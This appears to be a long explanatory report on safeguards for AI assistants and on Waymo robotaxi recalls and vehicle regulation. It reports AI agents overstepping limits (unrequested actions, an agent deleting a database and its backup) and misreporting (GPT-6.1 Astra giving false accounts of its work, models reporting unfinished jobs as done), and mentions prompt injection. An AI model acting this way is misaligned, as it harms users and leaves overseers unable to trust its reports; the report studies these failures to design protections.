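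Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the old default, according to the company's *Running auto mode in production*. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automatic check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, though the published tests cover only Claude Code.

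People who do not write software also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel, with no real money or data at stake. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of them necessary and seven beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed the unrequested ones 40% of the time. Some may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

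### Limits that the model cannot change

Yue's instruction to wait was part of the text that the model processed, whereas ordinary software enforces permissions and blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces. In Claude Code, for example, a "deny" rule applies in every mode, even the one that skips all other permission checks, according to Anthropic's documentation. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission only to read mail. If it had lacked permission to move or delete mail, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

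Narrow permissions are harder to choose when a task requires access that could also do harm. An assistant allowed to delete duplicate calendar entries could also delete the wrong entry. Users also hesitate to forbid actions outright. Yan asked one group to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Only ten of 35 people chose "never" for private data, although no task that day required the assistant to read private messages or bank records, so that rule would not have interfered with any of them. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision. In 56 cases, participants were prompted about an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

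Spending limits work best when the payment software enforces them. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test with inputs designed to mislead the agent, 79.4% of runs at one level produced a request to transfer money, but only 25 of 34,972 produced a transfer that the rules did not permit. Many of the requests were legitimate, and a payment to an approved recipient could still have had a false purpose. Owners also have to choose sensible limits. A cap of $50 per purchase would not have stopped the agent from buying Fowler's eggs, and without a daily cap, it would let an agent spend $1,000 in 20 purchases.

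### Undo and activity logs

Being able to undo an action protects people who approve it too quickly, as long as the agent cannot destroy the means of recovery. An assistant can move files to a trash folder that it has no permission to empty, or save a copy somewhere it cannot reach. PocketOS had a backup, but the agent could erase it along with the database. Like Nassi and colleagues, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan proposes this only for reversible actions, and the study did not test it. A countdown would not help someone who is asleep when a news digest runs at 5:30 a.m., so an action that cannot be reversed should wait for the user's approval.

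An activity log can expose an assistant's false report of its work, though it does not prevent harm. Qi and colleagues recommend records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, because a model that reports an unfinished job as complete could make the same false entry. The log also needs protection, since a full record may include medical emails and bank details. A user who approves prompts without reading them is unlikely to read 500 log entries, so the software should list deletions, payments and messages to new recipients first.

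### A day of requests

Yan's simulated day shows how often each design interrupts the user. The first three rows of the table are measured averages. The last row is calculated for an assistant that cannot read private data, moves deleted files to the trash without asking, and asks before it spends money or contacts anyone.

| Design | Prompts in the day | Unrequested actions carried out, of seven |
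|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 18 actions | 18 | 2.8 |
| A model decides when to ask | 10 | 3.2 |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| Narrow access, trash and selective prompts | About 9 | 1.8, plus one recoverable deletion |

With no safeguards, there would be no prompts and all seven unrequested actions would go ahead. In the calculated design, the assistant could not read the bank records or private messages, and the old timesheet it tried to delete would stay in the trash. Four unrequested actions would still go to the user for approval: the airport call, $12 of travel insurance, a $25 lounge pass and the public post. If people approved these as often as they did when asked about every action, an average of 1.8 would go ahead, and the harmless airport call would account for half of that.

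The advantage depends on the day's tasks. If the user asked what a friend had written about dinner, the assistant would need the user's permission to read private messages for that request. A spending limit would add little protection, because one high enough to pay for the ride to the airport might also cover the insurance and the lounge pass. The software could instead restrict that payment to the taxi company.

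Participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds approving 18 actions, or about eight seconds per prompt. At that rate, approving 200 actions a day would take about 26 minutes, and the fall in attention among Anthropic's testers suggests that the last prompts would offer little protection.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done (Mint, *OpenAI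 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*).

The model had improved at finishing tasks without giving up. Jain said it was still difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The decision is good evidence that a more capable model can be worse at respecting limits, and that a developer considered this problem serious enough to give up a planned release.

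It is much weaker evidence about the assistants people already use. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, and without failure rates outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or how much better the company's released models are. The UK's AI Security Institute did publish rates for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but they come from simulated cyberattacks without OpenAI's standard safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A consumer assistant's record would also depend on its permissions, since even a model that often ignored its instructions could not delete emails if it only had permission to read them.

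## Robotaxi faults that returned after repair, 2025–2026

Waymo discovered its cars' faults on public streets and had to repair them while it continued to sell rides, whereas OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because it had not yet released the model. Unlike an ordinary carmaker, Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so it can update the whole fleet's software in a week or two without having to contact owners. The table lists five recalls that the company filed within a year.

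| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past it | Software update, already complete |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; no final remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway roadworks at speed | Software update, complete by the end of June |
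| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; no final remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car stopped for a police officer, then moved off | Software update, already complete |

After Waymo had acted on school buses, floods and roadworks, its cars made similar mistakes again.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its swing-out stop sign is extended. In 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that was doing this, close to where students were getting off, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation. By early December Atlanta's schools knew of six cases and Austin's school district had counted 20, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In one Austin case, a car stopped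 briefly but started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote and NHTSA published. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

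The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while studying an increase in such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix before its next regular release, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The district said it recorded the 20th violation after Waymo had announced the repair.

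In its filing, Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had 20 citations, so at least eight had another cause, or one that Waymo had not yet identified. A correct repair of the August fault would not have prevented those.

### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

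The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver went past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Two days later there was another incident in Austin, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

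The five human drivers broke the same law and had less excuse than the car, which had asked for help. Their violations show why Waymo's record should be compared with that of human drivers. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymos encountered as well as the number they passed.

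The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "no." The question was poorly designed because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A mistaken "no" was also far more dangerous than a mistaken "yes," because it sent the car past children, whereas a "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could account for this difference, for example by keeping the car stopped after a "no" for as long as its cameras detect an extended stop arm.

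Even careful staff will make such mistakes regularly when they support a large fleet. If the cars sent agents 100 questions about school buses each school day, and the agents answered 199 of every 200 correctly, they would give one wrong answer every two school days on average.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the December recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had come after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

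That is good evidence of an improvement. Austin recorded 20 violations in roughly the first 15 weeks of the 2025 school year. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the NHTSA query, so at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded more than 25 in that period. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the September event that Waymo lists as the first known case did not result in a citation. The cars may still pass some buses without anyone reporting it. If improvements made around March ended the violations, the November 2025 update had not been enough.

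### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

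On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane next to them and entered lanes where people were working. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. It restricted freeway driving again the next day.

A couple riding through roadworks in a Waymo that month told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. It eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

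Waymo meant the June update to help its cars recognise roadworks, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow down when they might already be in a construction zone. The company also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June, and the update had reached the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly on the shoulder before officers blocked the shoulder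 too.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas where construction crews were working. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city the same day but continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults.

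Waymo told NHTSA that its cars enter closed lanes only in unusual circumstances and that none of the recent events had caused a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it halted at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

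Just before the car moved, the junction might have looked open, with no officer in view. The only reason to wait was a gesture the officer had made a few seconds earlier. A human driver remembers the gesture and treats it as binding until somebody cancels it. Software has to be designed to record the gesture, what the officer ordered and what would end the order.

It is hard to decide when the order should end. A car that waits for the same officer to wave it on may block the junction all afternoon if the officer has left, but one that drops the order after ten seconds will crash the same way again when a line of slow trucks takes 15 seconds to pass. It would be safer for the car to obey the order while the officer could still be standing behind the traffic, look again when its view clears, and ask remote staff what to do if the officer has gone. It is unclear from Waymo's account of the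 crash whether its software never stored the order or discarded it too soon.

Other systems have lost important information in similar ways. Uber's test car in Tempe discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and Summer Yue believed that her email agent had dropped her instruction to wait when its software summarised a long session. Both systems had the information before losing it, so better cameras would not have helped the car, and a better language model would not have helped the agent if it read a summary without the instruction. Tests can easily miss this fault. Even 1,000 trials in which a car halts correctly for an officer do not test its memory if the officer stays in view each time.

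More than four months passed between the crash and the first updates in mid-September, and Waymo finished installing them on 6 November.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software had detected the water and recognised that the car might not be able to get through, but it only slowed the car down, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault therefore lay in how the software responded to the water it had detected. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today.

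The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The changes did not affect how a car would respond if it still reached deep water. They depend on accurate forecasts and maps, and rain can flood a street that nobody had marked as a risk. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

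Restrictions like these are still a sensible first step. They take effect within hours and need little testing, because a car that stays in its depot cannot drive into a flood. However, they reduce the service available to riders. The freeway ban works the same way, and both restrictions require the company to know which conditions to exclude.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school hit a nine-year-old girl. It had turned into a side street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, went around its front and came quickly into the road from behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo hit her with the area around its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and her injuries did not require an ambulance, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped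 Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

This crash did not involve a repaired fault that returned, and a human driver might well have hit her too. As in the crash at the police junction, the car had to allow for somebody it could not detect. Children were arriving at a school, and the stationary queue could hide any of them. NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations.

Remote assistance worked much better here than it had in Austin 11 days earlier. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there. An agent in Novi called the emergency services, and only later directed the car to the kerb. In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise's car had started to pull over before its remote staff could intervene.

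### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut off about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. It later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 that day. But some cars had also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer.

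A made-up fleet shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. That keeps about seven agents busy, so a company with ten has some to spare. Then the lights fail, and every car needs an answer after every three minutes of driving. The ten agents can handle only 20 requests a minute. Almost the whole fleet is soon waiting, and each car stands still for about 37 minutes between three-minute drives. To keep the waits short, the company would need more than 130 agents, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

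This is an unusual common-cause failure because no car has to be faulty. The trouble arises when all the cars send reasonable questions to the agents in the same hour. It is also hard to find in a small trial, since twenty cars with the same ten agents would have come through the power cut with hardly any delay. A company can reduce the danger by letting cars make more decisions without an agent, by applying one answer to every car at the same junction, or by sending cars to park before the queue builds up. Giving cars more independence brings back the risk that the questions were meant to remove, because a car that never checks with an agent will sometimes drive on when it should have waited.

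CBS News reported that Waymos also disrupted traffic in San Francisco during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. Large public events create a milder form of the same problem, because many cars encounter closed streets, crowds and hand signals at the same time.

### Why the repairs failed

Waymo's engineers could find the August fault within weeks because they had the cars' records and a sudden increase to explain. Confirming that a repair worked takes longer because the situations that trigger these faults are rare. Suppose one freeway closure in 500 has a layout the software can't handle. Even if an update changed nothing, the cars would have a 67% chance of passing 200 closures without a mistake. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, engineers would need about 1,500 closures without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

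Those closures would also have to differ from one another. Of the 13 cars that entered freeway roadworks in April and May, 12 did so on two days. They ran the same software, so when one car misread a set of cones, the next to arrive was likely to misread it too, and driving past the same closure 1,500 times would test only one layout. The cars had been back on the freeways for more than three months before the first of the autumn incidents in Waymo's filing. If there were no others during those months, the update may have worked for a time, or the cars may not yet have met a layout that it failed to cover.

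The closed-lane incidents also differed from one another. In April the cars missed signs on a ramp. In May they drove between cones, and on 6 November there were no cones, only patrol cars moving slowly across the lanes. An engineer who replays the seven Bay Area drives in a simulator can confirm that the new software stops at those cones. The engineer can also move the cones, dim the lights or remove a sign, but somebody has to think of each variation. The software has to keep the car out of any lane the authorities have closed, however they closed it. Salay and colleagues found in 2017 that engineers cannot fully specify "pedestrian", and "closed lane" is no easier to specify, since flares, a parked truck or an officer's arm can all close one.

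For this reason it is a little unfair to call every repeat a failed repair. Waymo may have corrected the fault it found in May, and a different fault may have produced the same behaviour in October. The distinction is useful to the engineers who write the next update, but a construction worker behind the cones faces the same danger either way.

In the school-bus case, a car drove past a bus because an existing rule about not blocking buses interacted with new predictions of how others would behave. The new predictions may well have been better on average. Engineers cannot test every combination of features, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A car with 50 features has 1,225 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900, not counting combinations of three or more.

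The fixes can also create hazards. After the school-bus update, a car prioritizes staying still, which is right beside a stop arm but might leave it in the path of a bus trying to pull out. The roadworks update makes a car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. A car that slows by mistake on an open freeway may have traffic behind it moving at 65 mph. Waymo had seen this danger in October 2025, when one of its cars stopped in a lane of US 101 and two other vehicles collided.

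Updates to the car also do not change how the remote staff work. The November 2025 correction did not prevent the incident on East Oltorf Street, where the Waymo behaved well until it received the remote agent's answer. Training the agents, asking them clearer questions and showing them better pictures might have helped. Waymo would have to test those changes with people as well as in a simulator, because people get tired and copy each other.

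### Whether the incidents contradict the injury record

None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision, and neither did any school-bus violation that Waymo attributed to its August software, so these events do not change its 82% reduction in injury crashes. A company can have a low injury rate while its cars have a dangerous fault, as long as the fault has not yet hurt many people.

The injury comparison also leaves out freeways. Calculating a rate for closed lanes would require knowing how far the cars drove on freeways between 1 October and 9 November. The 11 incidents would amount to one every 455,000 miles if the cars drove five million miles, or one every 91,000 if they drove one million. Either rate would still need a human rate for comparison, and police do not record every driver who strays past a cone. The number of closures the cars passed would be a better basis than miles,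 because this error cannot happen on roads without construction zones.

None of the eleven entries led to a collision, but at the usual 95% confidence the true risk could still be as high as nearly one collision in every four entries. The evidence is weaker still because some cars entered the same closure together, and those entries are closer to one trial than to several. The DMV acted on the hazard before anyone was hurt, which seems right when crews work on foot beside fast traffic.

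Growth makes simple counts harder to interpret. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the crash rate per million miles was falling. Both can be true if the cars drove more than three times as far. Similarly, 11 incidents in the autumn could reflect more freeway driving than in the spring rather than worse software.

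## Who must prove safety, and who can stop a product

In November 2026, California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city service only because the state had rewritten its rules that April. Most other authorities have less targeted powers or must wait for evidence of harm before acting. The table compares the rules for the three products in December 2026.

| Product and place | What a company must show first | What it must report afterwards | Who can order a stop | Who pays for harm |
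|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US federal law | The maker certifies that the car meets vehicle standards, none of which tests how software drives | Serious crashes within five days, many lesser ones monthly | NHTSA, through a recall | Driver, owner or maker, as state courts decide |
| Cars, California | Test miles and a safety case, to get a permit | Crashes, miles, stranded cars, system failures | The DMV, which can limit, suspend or revoke a permit | As above; companies must have $5 million in cover |
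| Cars, Britain (not yet fully in force) | Safety good enough for government authorisation | Safety data and incidents | The government | The insurer first, which can then claim from the maker |
| Cars, UN draft | An audited safety system and a safety case | Problems found in use | National approval authorities | Left to national law |
| Cars, China | Safety good enough for a government permit | Accidents and faults | Ministries and city authorities | In Shenzhen, driver or owner first, who can then claim from the maker |
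| Devices, Britain | No shared factory passwords; a stated support period | Breaches of these rules | The product safety office | The maker, if a defect causes injury or damages property |
| Devices, EU | Secure design and support, from December 2027 | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, since September 2026 | National market authorities | The maker, including for faulty software |
| Devices, US | No general federal security rule | Physical hazards | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for physical hazards | As state courts decide |
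| Assistants, EU | Usually only that the user is dealing with AI | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | National authorities and the European Commission | The maker, for injury, property damage or lost personal data |

### American cars: the maker certifies itself

An American carmaker declares that its vehicle meets federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA does not approve the model before sale. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, because some standards assume a human driver. A maker can normally sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Zoox received such an exemption in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The limit does not affect Waymo, because its 4,488 driverless cars have ordinary controls.

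Most of what outsiders know about crashes comes from a reporting order that NHTSA loosened in 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June that year, requires a company to report a serious crash within five days if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash counts as serious if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle was towed.

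Less serious crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The federal record will therefore include a robotaxi that dents a parked car, but not one that another driver bumps from behind, causing $800 of damage. The order also covers crashes to which an automated car allegedly contributed without touching anything. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers leaves these crashes out.

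Before the change, companies had one day to report the worst crashes and had to report every crash of an automated car, even minor ones. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. It expects the changes to cut paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The longer deadline probably does little harm to investigations. The narrower scope does more harm, because a drop in reports after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold. NHTSA also no longer receives reports of Level 2 crashes in which a car is towed but no airbag deploys, nobody is taken to hospital and nobody outside a car is involved.

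A late or false report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. But companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions secret, as Tesla has, and they do not have to report mileage. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Bills that have not become law

Congress has considered a national law for years without passing one. A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 12 to 11 in February 2026. The bill would require makers to certify their systems against a safety case and would raise the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). It would also override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). That could weaken California's power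 to act as it did in November.

According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to routinely submit their safety cases to NHTSA. This is a serious gap because outsiders cannot challenge safety cases they have not seen.

A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would require each company to define its operational design domain and ban it from operating cars outside it. The ban would have applied to the Waymo that strayed onto US 101 in October 2025 without clearance for freeways.

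In May 2026, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with a section on driverless trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for these trucks. Makers would then certify, with a safety case, that their trucks were at least as safe as trucks with human drivers, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The bill deliberately leaves courts to decide who pays after a crash.

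The full House never voted on the bill. Congress will probably extend the existing highway law before it expires on 11 December and leave the matter to the members who take office in January, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, introduced the bill with the committee's Republican chairman and has discouraged calls for a better one, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

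The Trump administration is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA has set aside $5 million over three years to develop a national performance standard with an affiliate of SAE. On 8 July 2026, it warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, Mondaq reports. Until a standard exists, NHTSA has to treat bad driving as a defect, so it usually can't act until the bad driving has happened.

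### California's permits and partial bans

California requires a company to get permission before it runs a commercial self-driving service. Under rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, the company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies. For heavy trucks, each distance is 500,000 miles. The company must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

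The mileage proves very little about safety. American police record about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, a car as safe as an average driver would have an 85% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a recorded crash, and a car three times as dangerous would still have a 61% chance. The test can expose gross faults, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for everything else.

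Once the cars are in service, companies must report their mileage, system failures and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it. The mileage figures could fill the gap in the federal data that IIHS criticised, at least in California, if the DMV publishes them in a usable form. Companies must also send the DMV crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal order lapses, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

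Emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences of the violation matter more.

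The DMV's new power to impose partial bans may matter more. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency workers and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could then only suspend or revoke the company's permit, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain roads or weather, shorten its hours or put a person back in the car. Officials are more likely to use a limited penalty than one that closes a business. Under the old rules, the DMV acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign.

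The freeway order of 11 November used this power. To have the order lifted, Waymo must prove it has "taken effective corrective actions", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV has given no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). A second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, has its own requirements for robotaxi companies, and the April rules did not change them, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains.

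### Britain, the United Nations and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government does not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027. It planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Under the Act, the government decides which vehicles to authorise as self-driving, and a named company must answer for how each one drives. The government must also write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

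This benchmark is stricter than Waymo's, which compares its cars with the average driver, and it is harder to measure. But British courts already judge careless driving by almost the same test, applied to what the driver did in a particular situation. A regulator could likewise ask whether a careful driver would have passed the queue outside the Santa Monica school at 17 mph.

When the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. The insurer compensates victims and can then claim from the maker, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove a software fault. It is a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and this offence could cover omissions like those in Cruise's reports to NHTSA.

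Many countries approve car models before sale under shared UN regulations. Regulation 157 has covered Level 3 lane keeping since January 2021, and Mercedes's Drive Pilot met it. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving systems and sent it to the forum that adopts such rules. The forum scheduled a vote for June. A new regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after governments receive it, so carmakers could not use this one before about January 2027, even if the forum adopts it in June. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own cars, but each government would have to turn it into national law.

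China issues permits model by model. On 15 December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars for trials on specified roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one from BAIC at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Since February 2025, Chinese makers have also needed approval before adding automated driving through a software update. In the United States, no federal official had to approve the August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses. An official might not have found the fault, though, because Waymo's engineers missed it.

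### Passwords, support and a stalled label

British rules for connected devices took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers may not give every unit the same guessable password. They must publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The password rule addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. The support rule is weaker, because a maker can comply by announcing a very short period.

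Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. This reporting rule also covers devices already on sale. From 11 December 2027, new products must be secure by design, and makers must support them for at least five years unless people would normally use them for less. Makers of sensitive products such as smart locks, baby monitors and home voice assistants can assess their own compliance if they follow recognised standards, but otherwise need an outside assessor. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

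The requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities will be hard for assistants built on language models to meet, because security agencies and developers agree that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Makers will probably argue that they have limited what an injection can do, but it is not yet clear whether regulators will accept that. The duty to report a flaw begins only when someone malicious uses it, so the calendar attack that researchers demonstrated on Gemini would not have triggered that duty.

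The United States relied on a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, meant to help shoppers recognise secure devices. The FCC, the country's communications regulator, approved the label in March 2024. It then investigated the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the company it had chosen to run the scheme, and UL withdrew in December 2025 before any product had carried the label. California has required unique passwords or an equivalent since 2020, but no federal law does so for consumer devices in general.

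### Assistants and the new liability law

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay changes little for an assistant that manages a calendar or the lights, because it is not normally high-risk. Its provider must mainly tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and avoid banned practices such as harmful manipulation.

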